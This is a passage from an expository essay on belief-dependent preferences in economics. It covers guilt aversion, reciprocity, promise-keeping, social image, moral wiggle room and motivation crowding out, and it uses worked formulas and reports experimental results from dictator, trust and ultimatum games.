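Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) give a small example in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*. Bob can take $4 or share it evenly with Ann, who has no move. He likes money, but he would pay θ dollars to reduce Ann's disappointment by a dollar, where her disappointment is how much less she gets than she expected. If Ann thinks Bob will share with probability q, she expects 2q dollars. Taking the money is then worth 4 − 2θq to Bob, and sharing is worth 2, so he shares if θq is at least 1. With θ = 2, he shares if Ann thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he will. But Bob can't see q, so his choice depends on his second-order beliefs, meaning his beliefs about what Ann expects.

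Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced such games in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). They let utility depend only on the beliefs players hold before the first move, and they considered only equilibria in which everyone's beliefs are correct. Their model therefore can't represent someone who cares what other people conclude from her choice, since they form those beliefs after she acts. And if all beliefs are correct from the start, nobody ever changes her mind about what another player thinks or intends. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Dynamic Psychological Games* (2009) removed these limits by letting utility depend on beliefs as they change during play, on other people's beliefs and on a player's own plans.

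Standard games can already represent some concerns with beliefs. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) describes a student whose teacher asks him a yes-or-no question that he doesn't know the answer to. A right guess is worth 5 to him, passing −2, and a wrong guess −5, or −15 if a classmate knows the answer and will see that he was wrong. So he guesses if he thinks the classmate doesn't know the answer (an average of 0, against −2 for passing) and passes if he thinks she does (−5 against −2). Bayesian games, the standard way to model games with incomplete information, handle this easily because her belief concerns a fact that he doesn't control.

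A Bayesian game can't represent a player who wants to surprise someone, because surprise depends on what the other person expected him to do. The players' beliefs in such a game cover facts about the world and about each other, but not the actions they are about to take. Bjorndahl and colleagues fix this by giving each player an intended action that others can have beliefs about, and they show that the psychological games of 1989 fit into the enlarged framework. The receiver's expectation in a dictator game is also about what someone will do, so modeling it requires either this extension or psychological game theory.

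### A tip and a gift

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's main example of guilt is a passenger who takes a taxi from the airport in a foreign country and tips what she believes the driver expects. If she has M dollars, tips t and thinks he expects τ, her utility is

U = M − t − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

Each dollar she adds to a tip below τ costs her a dollar and spares her θ dollars' worth of guilt. She therefore tips exactly τ if θ is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. A passenger with θ = 1.5 tips $5 in a country where she thinks drivers expect $5, and nothing in one where she thinks they expect nothing. Her utility function is the same in both countries, but a learner that looked only at payoffs would have to conclude that she became less generous when she travelled from the first to the second.

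Dana and colleagues adapted this idea to explain their exits. They propose that a dictator's utility is

U = X − m − a|μ − m|

where X is the sum she has, m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the receiver expects and a measures how much she minds departing from it. Suppose X is $10 and μ is $5. For gifts of up to $5, the formula becomes

U = 10 − m − a(5 − m) = 10 − 5a + (a − 1)m

If a is above 1, U rises with m up to $5, so she gives $5. She never gives more, because a larger gift would cost her more money and depart further from what he expects. If a is below 1, U falls with m, so she gives nothing and her utility is 10 − 5a.

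Now suppose she can leave with $9. The receiver hears nothing and expects nothing, so μ is zero and the dictator's utility is 9. She prefers this to keeping all $10 in the game if 10 − 5a < 9, which means a is above 0.2. A dictator with a between 0.2 and 1 would therefore give nothing if she had to play, because she doesn't mind the receiver's expectation enough to spend $5 meeting it, but she would pay $1 to leave.

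| Option | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and give nothing | 9.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay and give $5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave with $9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The formula explains why some dictators chose to leave after keeping all the money, but it predicts far too many exits among those who gave. A dictator whose a is above 1 gives μ and keeps 10 − μ, so the formula predicts that she will leave whenever μ is more than a dollar. In the two studies, only 17 of the 43 givers left.

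The private game is even harder for the formula to explain. A receiver who will never know that anyone divided the money expects nothing, so μ is zero and every dollar given lowers the dictator's utility. The formula therefore predicts that nobody will give, but 13 of the 24 dictators did. The absolute value adds to the problem by penalizing an unexpected gift as a departure from expectations, whereas the taxi passenger's formula has no penalty for generosity. Dana and colleagues offer their formula only as a first step.

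To represent people who also care how the receiver fares, we could add b dollars of utility for each dollar he gets. A dictator who thinks he expects $5 will then give it if a + b is above 1. After giving it, she will turn down the exit only if 5 + 5b is more than 9, which requires b to be above 0.8. So the gift alone tells us only about the sum of the two motives, but refusing the exit shows that she cares about the receiver's money. This still doesn't explain the private gifts, because she gives nothing in private if b is constant and below 1, and gives everything if b is high enough to outweigh both the cost and the penalty. To get a private gift of $5, we have to assume that she values the receiver's first dollars more than her own and his later dollars less than her own.

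The exits also fit Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition of guilt less well than they seem to. In their theory, guilt depends on what the other person expected at the outset, and the receivers in the exit experiment expected nothing because nobody had told them about a game. Taken strictly, the theory predicts neither gifts nor exits. It applies only if μ means what a receiver would think he was due after reading the instructions, which is hard to separate from what he would think of someone who gave him less. The exits are therefore better evidence that beliefs matter than that guilt is the reason.

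### Expectations that depend on the answer

A driver expects what passengers usually give, and passengers give what they think he expects, so his expectation isn't fixed in advance like the fare. If every passenger has θ above 1, the same people with the same utility functions can sustain a custom of tipping $5, $2 or nothing. As with the couple choosing between the opera and the boxing, an analyst has to work out expectations and choices together. An observer who knows only the size of the tips can't infer θ from them, beyond concluding that passengers who tip mind disappointing drivers, assuming they have no other motive.

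Utility can also depend on what a person expects of herself. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model of disappointment, someone compares what she gets with what she had planned on. Suppose she can take 60 cents or bet on a coin toss that pays $2 or nothing, and that each dollar by which she falls short of her expectation is as bad for her as losing another $2. If she planned to take the 60 cents, taking it is worth 0.60, while betting is worth only 0.40 on average because she would be disappointed if she lost. If she planned to bet, she expected a dollar on average. Betting is then worth 0 on average, while taking the 60 cents is worth −0.20 because it leaves her 40 cents short. She therefore does best to carry out whichever plan she made.

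When a person's utility depends on her beliefs, she can make two different choices from the same menu without being indifferent, making a mistake or changing her tastes. In most models of choice, at least one of those would have to be true. A learner would need to know her plan to interpret what she did.

### Kindness and intentions

Guilt depends on what the other person expects to receive. Reciprocity depends on what he meant to do. Rabin gave the first formal account of it in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), for games in which everyone moves at once, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended it to games with successive moves in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004). Battigalli and Dufwenberg summarise the later version. Player i's kindness to player j is

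κ_ij = (what i believes j will get) − ½(the most + the least that i believes j could have got from i's options)

and i's utility is

u_i = π_i + θ · κ_ij · κ_ji

where π_i is i's own payoff. The product is positive if both are kind or both are unkind, so a player with a high θ wants to match the treatment she thinks she is getting.

One of their examples shows how this upsets the usual way of solving games. A man can leave a woman with $5, or he can put her in charge of $10. If he puts her in charge, she either takes $9 and leaves him $1 or gives him $9 and keeps $1. Let p be the probability he attaches to her taking the $9. By putting her in charge, he expects her to get 9p + (1 − p), which is 8p + 1. His kindness is therefore

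8p + 1 − ½(5 + 8p + 1) = 4p − 2

He is kind if he expects her to take the $9 and unkind if he expects her to give it to him. Her kindness is 1 − 5 = −4 if she takes and 9 − 5 = 4 if she gives. With θ = 1, her utility is 9 − 4(4p − 2) from taking and 1 + 4(4p − 2) from giving, so she gives if p is above 0.75 and takes if it is below.

Analysts normally solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last player's best choice first and then moving to the choice before it. With ordinary utilities, the woman's best choice doesn't depend on what the man was thinking, but here it does. If he is sure she will take, she wants to repay his kindness by giving, and if he is sure she will give, she wants to punish his greed by taking. Either prediction would be wrong, and the only expectation that can be correct is that she takes three times out of four.

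Kindness also explains why people might refuse an offer in one situation but accept it in another. Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game offers the responder $1 out of $10. If he expects her to accept and could have given her $5 instead, his kindness is 1 − ½(5 + 1) = −2. If his only alternative was to give her nothing, it is 1 − ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. If he had no alternative, it is zero. Accepting would give him $9 and refusing would give him nothing, so her kindness is 4.5 if she accepts and −4.5 if she refuses. In the first case, accepting is worth 1 − 9θ to her and refusing is worth 9θ, so she refuses even if θ is as low as 0.06. In the other two cases she accepts, whatever her θ.

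An outcome-only model can't make this distinction, because the responder chooses between ($9, $1) and ($0, $0) each time. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested the distinction in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) with small ultimatum games in which the unequal offer stayed the same and the proposer's alternative changed. Dana and colleagues report that people objected less to the unequal result when the proposer couldn't have chosen an equal one. The result agrees with Blount's experiment with the random device, but it is harder to dismiss because a human proposer made the offer and only his alternative changed.

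The result shows that payoffs aren't enough, but not that this formula is right. The average of the best and worst options is a rather arbitrary standard of neutral treatment, and it can fail badly. If the proposer could also have set off a bomb that cost each player $100, the worst payoff he could have given her would be −$100, and the same stingy offer would score about +48 for kindness. Rabin avoids this by ignoring options that hurt both players, as do Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger in a different way.

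Anger may also explain why responders refuse stingy offers. A responder who dislikes inequality should make the same decision whether she commits in advance or waits for the offer, but one who refuses out of anger may need to receive the offer first. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) found more refusals when responders reacted to an actual offer, which fits anger better than a stable dislike of unequal payoffs.

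None of this explains giving in the dictator game, because the receiver has done nothing for the dictator to repay or punish. If beliefs explain her gift, they must be beliefs about what he expects or what he will think.

### Guesses about guesses

The obvious way to test for guilt aversion is to ask people what they think others expect. Dufwenberg and Gneezy did this first, in *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game* (2000). They paid receivers to guess how much they would get and paid givers to guess the receivers' guesses. Givers who thought receivers expected more generally gave more.

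The most influential test is in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), by Charness and Dufwenberg. Player A chooses In or Out. If A chooses Out, each gets $5. If A chooses In, player B decides whether to roll a die. Not rolling gives B $14 and A nothing. Rolling gives B $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12 and otherwise nothing, which also averages $10.

A learns only his own payoff, so when he gets nothing he can't tell whether B was selfish or he was unlucky. Battigalli (2025), in *Trust and Guilt Aversion*, notes that this may matter for image concerns. B can only partly hide a selfish choice, since A gets nothing far more often if she doesn't roll. Guilt should affect B whether or not A finds out, because A loses the money either way.

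If B thinks A assigns probability q to her rolling, she thinks he expects 10q dollars. Using average payoffs, not rolling is worth 14 − 10θq to her and rolling is worth 10, so she rolls if θq is above 0.4. A selfish A would give up a sure $5 only if he expected at least $5 from going In. If B reasons this way, she concludes that q is at least one half, and she rolls if θ is above 0.8. A's decision to trust her therefore gives her a reason to feel guilty about letting him down. Similarly, if B promises to roll and knows that A believes her, not rolling becomes more painful.

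Charness and Dufwenberg asked the Bs what they thought the As expected. In the 45 pairs that played with these payoffs and no messages, the Bs who rolled thought on average that the As had put the chance of rolling at 54.2%. The average was lower among the Bs who didn't roll, at 39.6%, as guilt aversion predicts.

However, Charness and Dufwenberg point out that the same pattern would appear if the Bs' choices shaped their beliefs. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A woman who rolls because she likes equal shares may think that most people would roll and that the As know it. She will then report that A expected her to roll, even though his expectation had nothing to do with her decision.

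Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that some economists also object on principle to using beliefs as data, because nobody can observe a belief the way they can observe a purchase. They reply, reasonably, that this would rule out introspection and much of what people use language for. But they admit that beliefs are delicate to measure. It may matter whether people state their beliefs before or after choosing, and whether they are paid for accuracy. Experimenters also can't simply look for people who feel guilty. Someone who shares to avoid guilt has nothing to feel guilty about afterwards, so the people whom guilt affects most may never report feeling it.

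### Showing people what others expect

To avoid false consensus, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (*Testing Guilt Aversion*, 2007; journal version 2010) asked the receivers what they expected, instead of asking the givers to guess, and showed each giver her partner's answer before she chose. If his answer influenced her, it couldn't be because she had projected her own intentions onto him.

They did this with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In the first experiment, dictators divided 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) behind a screen, so that not even the experimenters knew who gave what. In the second, one player could send another 50 Norwegian kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five, and the recipient decided how much to return. The third repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's die game.

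| Experiment | Pairs analysed | What people did | What partners had guessed, on average | Correlation between guess and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | Gave 24% | 32% | −0.08 (p = 0.50) |
| Trust game | 88 | Returned 43% | 41% | 0.09 (p = 0.43) |
| Die game | 44 | 61% rolled | 43% | −0.07 (p = 0.65) |

In the die game, the Bs who rolled had seen an average guess of 41.6%, and those who didn't roll had seen 45.7%. The gap that Charness and Dufwenberg had found slightly reversed, though the reversal is well within chance. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that false consensus probably produced the earlier correlations.

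Any one of these experiments could have missed a modest effect. The trust game data, for example, are compatible with a correlation of almost 0.3. Pooling the three correlations gives a more precise estimate of about −0.01, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.13. Guilt aversion made little difference to how these students chose on average, unless something about the design suppressed it.

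Battigalli and Dufwenberg think the givers' suspicion of the experimenters might explain why the receivers' guesses had no effect. The receivers didn't know that anyone would see their guesses, since otherwise they could have exaggerated them to get more money. Ellingsen and colleagues told the givers this so that they would take the guesses as honest. But a giver who learns that the experimenters withheld this from her partner may wonder what they are withholding from her. This is a fair worry, although other experimenters have kept using the method, and it isn't obvious why suspicion would eliminate the effect of the guesses while leaving people about as generous as usual.

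Perhaps people respond to expectations only when they find them reasonable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that a driver who expected the passenger to hand over her whole wallet would annoy her so much that she might enjoy giving him nothing. Some later dictator experiments found that gifts rise with the receiver's expectation up to a point, then fall. A single correlation could miss this pattern. But when Ellingsen and colleagues left out the six receivers who had expected more than half, the correlation between expectations and gifts in their dictator game was still −0.01.

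Guilt and reciprocity could also cancel each other out. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the more confident A is that B will roll, the guiltier B should feel about not rolling. But A's decision to go In also looks less kind, because he expects to gain from it and expects B to get $10 rather than $14. By the kindness formula, going In scores 4.5 if A is sure that B won't roll and only 2.5 if he is sure that she will. If some Bs are guilt-averse and others reciprocate, the average response to A's expectation could be close to zero even though every B cares about it. This may well partly explain the results of the two trust games, but it can't explain those of the dictator game, where the correlation was no higher even though the receiver makes no choice that could be kind or unkind.

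### Switching partners

Charness and Dufwenberg argued that promises work by raising expectations. Vanberg (2008) suspected that people simply dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. To separate the two explanations, he let pairs of players exchange messages and then gave some of them new partners. Only the player deciding how to treat the other knew about the switch. The new partner might have received a promise from someone else and still be counting on it.

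A deciding player who mainly wants to avoid disappointing people should act much the same after the switch, because her new partner's hopes are as high as her old partner's were. But if she mainly wants to keep her word, the switch should matter a great deal, because she never promised the new partner anything. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Vanberg's results supported the second account. That account needs no beliefs in the utility function, only a record of who promised what to whom, and it comes close to treating promise-keeping as a norm.

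Vanberg's switch randomly varied whether the deciding player had made a promise to her current partner, but not what she thought that partner expected. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) designed an experiment that randomly varied this belief, and Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg, Papa and Passarelli (2019) designed one that varied both promises and expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg read this literature as mixed, with some studies favouring guilt and others favouring keeping one's word, but they find that most work on guilt aversion in general supports the theory. Much of that support comes from correlations with self-reported beliefs, and false consensus can produce such correlations, so counting studies probably overstates the evidence for the theory.

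More recent designs also try to separate guilt from a dislike of unequal payoffs. *Guilt, Inequity, and Gender in a Dictator Game* (Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) varies both the dictators' beliefs and the players' starting sums, so that a change in giving can't come from the dictators' own projections.

*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) varies only what the trusting player starts with. Guilt and inequality aversion then predict opposite effects. Someone who risks a larger sum presumably expects more in return, so a guilt-averse partner should share more often. But a partner who dislikes being behind should share less often with someone who is already well off. Earlier work by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) is consistent with the guilt prediction, since people rewarded trust more often when the trusting player had given up a more attractive alternative.

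When Stringhi doubled the starting sum, the proportion of partners who shared fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, and the proportion of players who trusted them fell from 34.4% to 14.1%. Stringhi reads this as strong support for inequality aversion. The result does count against the idea that a costlier act of trust creates more guilt, but the players' expectations fell by about as much as the sharing did. Partners who did only what they thought others expected would therefore also have shared less often. A dislike of having less than the other player may have started the fall, and lower expectations may have deepened it.

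Li and Cox's *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?* keeps the payoffs the same and changes what the trusting player finds out. He can settle for $10 each or trust his partner to divide a larger amount, which is set by a coin toss. If the toss goes well, she can split the money evenly, so that each gets $25, or take $35 and leave him $15. If it goes badly, an even split also gives him $15. In one version he never learns the result of the toss, so a payment of $15 could be an even split. In the other he does learn it and can tell if she cheated him.

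When the coin toss stayed secret, 29 of 36 partners took the $35, compared with 23 of 35 when it would be revealed. The difference is in the expected direction but weak (p = 0.08, one-sided test). When trust was worth little, cheating left the player who had trusted the partner with nothing, so he could tell he had been cheated in both versions, and Li and Cox found no clear difference between them.

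If the difference is real, guilt in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's simplest sense doesn't explain it. That kind of guilt depends on how far his payment falls short of what he expected, and $15 falls equally short whether or not he knows where it came from. To explain the difference, the partners would have to mind his knowing that they had cheated him.

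## The case for a private preference plus a concern for image

The partners in Li and Cox's experiment may have cheated less when the truth would come out because they cared what the other player would think of them. Many economists model such worries by assuming that people have a private preference and also an image concern, meaning that they care what others, or they themselves, will conclude about their character from what they do. A simple version reads:

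U(a, t) = V(a, t) + μ · E[t | a]

Here a is the person's action and t is her type, a trait such as generosity that nobody else can observe directly. V is how much she likes the action and its results, E[t | a] is observers' estimate of her type after they see the action, and μ measures how much she cares about that estimate. Observers have to consider which kinds of people usually take the action, so the same gift can look generous in one place and stingy in another. Game theorists call this a signalling game.

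Like concern for image, guilt aversion makes utility depend on what someone else believes. A guilt-averse dictator cares how much money the receiver expected to get, while an image-conscious dictator cares what he thinks of her once he has seen what he got. Suppose he expected $5 and receives nothing, but believes that a computer made the decision. Her guilt is the same as if he knew she had made it, because he is still $5 short, but her image hasn't suffered. Now suppose he expected nothing and a bystander watches her keep all the money. She has disappointed nobody, but she may still care what the bystander, who had no money at stake, thinks of her.

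### Dressing like everyone else

Douglas Bernheim used a signalling game in 1994 to explain why people with different tastes often behave identically. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a small example based on his model. People differ in how brightly they like to dress, with favourite brightnesses t spread evenly between 0 and 2. Observers see the brightness c that someone wears but not the one she prefers, and the most fashionable taste to have is 1. Her utility is

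U = −(t − c)² − (1 − t_c)²

where t_c is the average taste that observers attribute to people who wear c.

Suppose everyone wears 1. Observers then learn nothing from anyone's clothes and assume everyone has the average taste, 1. A woman whose favourite is 1.8 loses 0.8², or 0.64, by dressing more dully than she would like. If she wore 1.8 instead, and observers took her for someone with the most extreme taste, she would lose (1 − 2)², or 1, in status, so she conforms. Nobody's favourite is more than 1 away from the fashion, so nobody else gains by dressing differently. But if observers would find out her taste anyway, she would wear 1.8, because her clothes could no longer change their opinion.

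This depends on what observers infer about someone who breaks the norm. Bayes' rule doesn't determine that, because nobody breaks the norm in equilibrium. If observers assumed that people like whatever they wear, t_c would equal c, and the woman's best choice would be halfway between her own taste and the fashion, at 1.4. Everyone else would also go halfway, so people with different tastes would wear different clothes.

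Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, argue that real observers are often naive in this way, partly because people underestimate how far social pressure shapes what others do. In their version of Bernheim's model, workers would privately like to work anything from 0 to 20 hours a day, and their colleagues most admire someone who would like to work 10. If esteem has a weight of 1.25 relative to the worker's own preference, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who would like to work at least 2 hours works 10.5. Even the most admired worker then works half an hour more than he wants to. If esteem has a weight of only 0.25, hours rise with preferences. A worker who would like to work 5 hours works 6.5, and colleagues who understand the pressure on him correctly infer that he would like to work 5. Patel and Cartwright show that when observers are naive, norms are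 less likely to arise and a narrower range of behaviour could become a norm.

Like the workers' colleagues, a value learner has to infer what they prefer from the hours they work. In the office where esteem matters little, it could infer that someone who works 6.5 hours prefers 5 if it knew how much weight workers put on esteem. If it took the hours at face value, it would conclude that he prefers 6.5. In the office with the norm, someone who works 10.5 hours might prefer anything from 2 to 20, and watching him for another year wouldn't narrow that range.

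### Why people give exactly half

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, apply the same approach to the dictator game. Typically, 20 to 30% of dictators give exactly half, few give slightly less, and hardly any give more. A taste for fairness doesn't easily explain this. If utility is smooth, giving one cent less than half does almost no harm to fairness but saves the dictator a whole cent, so even very fair-minded people should give a little less than half. Fehr and Schmidt's formula avoids this problem only because it has a kink at equality.

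Andreoni and Bernheim add the assumption that people like others to see them as fair. A dictator who gives a share x of the money gets

U = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½)

Her type t is how much she cares about fairness, and her image m is how much her audience thinks she cares about it. F rises with the share she keeps and with m. G is highest at an equal split and falls smoothly on either side.

Below half, giving more is a good way to look fair, because a fair-minded dictator minds it less than a selfish one does. Each dictator therefore gives more than she would in private, to set herself apart from people slightly less fair than she is. This doesn't work above half, because giving 60% is as unequal as giving 40%, and the people who mind inequality most dislike it most. The fairest dictators therefore all give exactly half. Nobody gives 48%, because keeping the extra 2% would make a dictator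 look less fair than those who give half. The more people care about their image, the more of them give half, which fits the finding that dictators give less when they are anonymous and more when they face the receiver.

### Hiding behind chance

If people give to look fair, they should give less when observers might blame the result on bad luck. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 120 economics undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each dictator divided $20 with a partner, knowing that everyone in the room would later learn who the dictators were and how much their partners had received. But a random outcome sometimes replaced the dictator's decision, with a probability that everyone knew. In one version, the random outcome gave the partner either nothing or the full $20, with equal odds, and in the other it gave either $1 or $19. Nobody else could tell whether the dictator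 or chance had produced the result.

Each dictator played with four different probabilities of intervention, from zero to 75%. She made a decision only after learning that chance had not intervened and that her choice would count. She therefore chose from the same divisions with the same payoffs each time, and an outcome-only model predicts that she would choose the same division each time, apart from random error. These are the results for the 29 dictators in the $1 version:

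| Gift | No chance of intervention | 75% chance of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

Almost no dictators gave $1 when the amount could only have been their own choice, but almost half did when chance could have been responsible. In the version where chance might leave the partner with nothing, the selfish choices moved to $0, and none of the 30 dictators gave $1 at any probability. This makes it hard to argue that dictators only felt less responsible when chance was likely to decide the outcome, because they would then have kept all $20 in both versions.

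Guilt aversion doesn't explain the shift either. When chance intervened, the partner got $10 on average. At a 75% chance of intervention, he could therefore expect at least $7.50 even if every dictator kept everything, about as much as when dictators alone decided. His expectations therefore gave dictators no reason to give less. The chance of intervention did change how much he could conclude about the dictator from getting $1.

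The sample of 59 dictators was small, the publicity was unusually strong, and each dictator faced all four probabilities, so they could see what was varying. The first increases in the probability produced the largest changes, and going from 50% to 75% made no statistically significant difference. But the model predicted precisely where the selfish choices would fall, and the prediction was correct in both versions. The 34% who still gave half had an excellent excuse not to, which suggests that many people have a private preference for fairness as well as a concern for their image. Andreoni and Bernheim say their model also explains why dictators pay to exit.

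An image-conscious person who has behaved well should dislike hidden choices, because she gets no credit for them. Chao and Chapman (2020), in *Saving Face Through Preference Signaling and Obligation Avoidance*, tested whether such people would pay to reveal what they had done. In their online trust game, the first player could pass on $1, which became $3, and the second player decided how much of the $3 to send back. Half the time, a computer overrode her decision and sent back nothing. After deciding, she could pay 10 cents for a message to the first player. If the computer overrode her, the message would tell him how much she had tried to send back. He didn't know the message existed, so he would have drawn no conclusion from not getting one.

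Of 48 second players, 21 (44%) were willing to pay to send the message. It would not have given the first player any money, so a concern for payoffs can't explain their choice. When the money had been passed on because of a coin toss rather than the first player's decision, only 8 of 48 (17%) would pay. People apparently cared much more about looking fair to someone who had been kind to them. When the message would also cost the first player 10 cents, 12 of 50 (24%) still wanted to send it, so they were willing to reduce his payoff to improve his opinion of them. Some senders may have meant to be kind by telling him that nobody had cheated him, but that is also a concern for what he believes.

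Chao and Chapman also found people avoiding situations that would give them something to live up to. In a second study, one player could give the other 50 cents, and then they swapped roles for a $2 game. When recipients could turn down the 50 cents, 20% did, and dictators in the $2 game kept more than when no one could refuse. An observer who inferred preferences from payoffs alone would conclude that the people who refused didn't want 50 cents.

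### When a reward spoils a good deed

Wanting to look generous can also make people respond to money in the wrong direction. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, divide the motives for a good deed into three kinds. The intrinsic motive is how much someone values contributing, the material motive is what she is paid for it, and the reputational motive is what observers will think of her. If she contributes an amount a and receives a reward y for each unit, her utility is

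U = (v_a + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + μ_a · E[v_a | a, y] − μ_y · E[v_y | a, y]

Here v_a is the value she places on contributing, v_y is the value she places on money, and C(a) is the time or effort that contributing takes. The last two terms represent her reputation. She wants observers to think she cares a lot about the cause and not much about money, and the weights on both terms rise with the number of people who will hear what she did.

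Suppose 100 people could give blood, which costs each of them the equivalent of $10 in time and discomfort. Twenty committed donors value giving at $15, 50 moderates value it at $6, and 30 people place no value on it. Everyone gains 50 cents of satisfaction for each dollar by which observers think they value giving. (To keep the example simple, nobody minds looking greedy.)

Without payment, the committed donors and the moderates give. Observers who see someone give blood estimate that she values it at $8.60, the average among these 70 people, and their esteem is worth $4.30 to her. A moderate therefore gets $6 − $10 + $4.30 = $0.30 from giving and nothing from staying away.

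Now the hospital offers $12, which the 30 others want but the rest are too well off to care about. The 30 start giving, and observers can no longer tell whether a donor came to help or for the money. The moderates stop:

| | No payment | $12 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 committed donors | Give | Give |
| 50 moderates | Give | Stay away |
| 30 who want the money | Stay away | Give |
| Average value that donors place on giving | $8.60 | $6 |
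| Average value that the others place on giving | $0 | $6 |
| Total donors | 70 | 50 |

Giving blood no longer distinguishes a moderate from people who don't give, so she has only the $6 value she places on giving to weigh against a cost of $10. An outcome-only model can't explain why she stopped, because the patient gets the same blood and she would get $12 more than before.

The example works because people differ both in how much they care about the cause and in how much they care about money. Bénabou and Tirole point out that in signalling models where people differ in only one respect, paying for something gets more of it, as usual. Praise can backfire in a similar way. If some people want admiration more than others do, publicising good deeds leads observers to suspect that donors only wanted the publicity, which is why boasting about a gift tends to defeat its purpose. Observers' conclusions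 also depend on how common giving is. If nearly everyone gives, someone who doesn't looks unusually selfish, and people may give mostly to avoid the stigma.

Some evidence of such effects comes from outside dictator games. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini in which schoolchildren collected less for charity when they were paid according to results, and in which parents picked up their children from day care late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Neither result shows that image was the reason, since parents may have decided that the fine entitled them to be late. Funk's 2005 study of voting by post in Switzerland is stronger evidence. Voting by post took less effort than going to a polling station, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities, where people had presumably been most likely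 to notice who turned up. Bénabou and Tirole also accept that incentives often work as economists expect, so the theory has to explain when they don't.

### Choosing not to know

People sometimes protect their image by not finding out what their choice will do to someone else. Dana, Weber and Kuang showed this in 2007 with a dictator game that had two options and two possible sets of payoffs:

| Option | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
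|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the receiver | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the receiver |
| B | $5 for each | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the receiver |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the receiver would get four more. In another version, a coin toss had decided which payoffs applied, and dictators could click a button to find out for free. About half didn't click, and when interests conflicted, only 37% chose B.

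Anyone who prefers an equal $5 each to $6 and $1 should click to find out whether interests conflict. If they do, she can choose B, and if they don't, she can take $6 without guilt. An outcome-only model therefore predicts that about 74% will choose B in both versions. To explain the fall to 37%, we would have to assume that many people prefer not to know what the right thing is, even though they would do it if they knew.

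A click takes some effort, though, and people may prefer harm that results from doing nothing. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these explanations by having dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the receiver's payoffs. Both options required an action and took the same time. Not even the experimenters knew who chose what. The results were similar. When dictators knew that interests conflicted, 78% chose B. When they could avoid knowing, 22% chose B and 53% avoided knowing. Larson and Capra report a p-value of 0.028, but their percentages fit groups of only nine dictators each, and for groups that small, 0.028 is the result of a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.06.

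The finding has since been tested in much larger samples. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, covers 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. So the effect is real, but much smaller than the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

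It's less clear whose opinion the dictators were worried about. A receiver who gets $1 can't tell whether the dictator knew how her choice would affect him, so avoiding the information might protect her from his judgement. Larson and Capra suggest that this could explain why, in their experiment, three of the five dictators who learned that interests conflicted still took the $6. But the dictators were anonymous, and the receivers never learned who had looked, so many researchers think people avoid the information to protect their self-image.

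Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, ask how this could work, given that the dictator knows perfectly well that she chose not to look. In their model, a person decides whether to do something that costs her c and may or may not benefit others:

U = a · (θW − c) − k · I + μ · E[θ | what she knew, what she did]

If she acts, a is 1. W is the benefit to others, which may be zero, and θ is how much she cares about it. If she finds out what W is, I is 1 and she incurs a cost k. The last term is what she, or her future self, will conclude about θ. This assumes that people don't fully know their own motives and judge themselves partly by what they have done, much as an outsider would.

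Someone who cares a little about others can refuse to look, and so avoid both the expense of being generous and the clearest evidence that she is selfish. Refusing does damage her self-image, because the people who care most about others do look. But looking and then taking the money would damage it more, since in this model only completely selfish people do that.

To test this, Grossman and van der Weele varied when dictators could get the information. Some could look before choosing, while others could look only after deciding what to do in each case. More dictators avoided the information when it came before the choice, whereas people who care only about payoffs should skip it more often when it comes too late to use. Receivers knew the same things in both groups, so their opinion can't explain the difference. In another experiment, some dictators gave up money to remain ignorant, which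 no concern for payoffs would lead them to do.

These results are good evidence against outcome-only models, but only moderate evidence for self-image. People may also avoid the information because they don't want to face an unpleasant choice. Once they have chosen, they no longer have that reason to avoid it and may look out of curiosity. Grossman's own earlier test of self-signalling in giving found no support for it. The self-image model also predicts that people who choose to look will be more generous than people who have the information forced on them. But in the original experiment, 75% of the dictators who looked chose B when interests conflicted, almost the same as the 74% of those who were simply told.

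### At the door and at the gym

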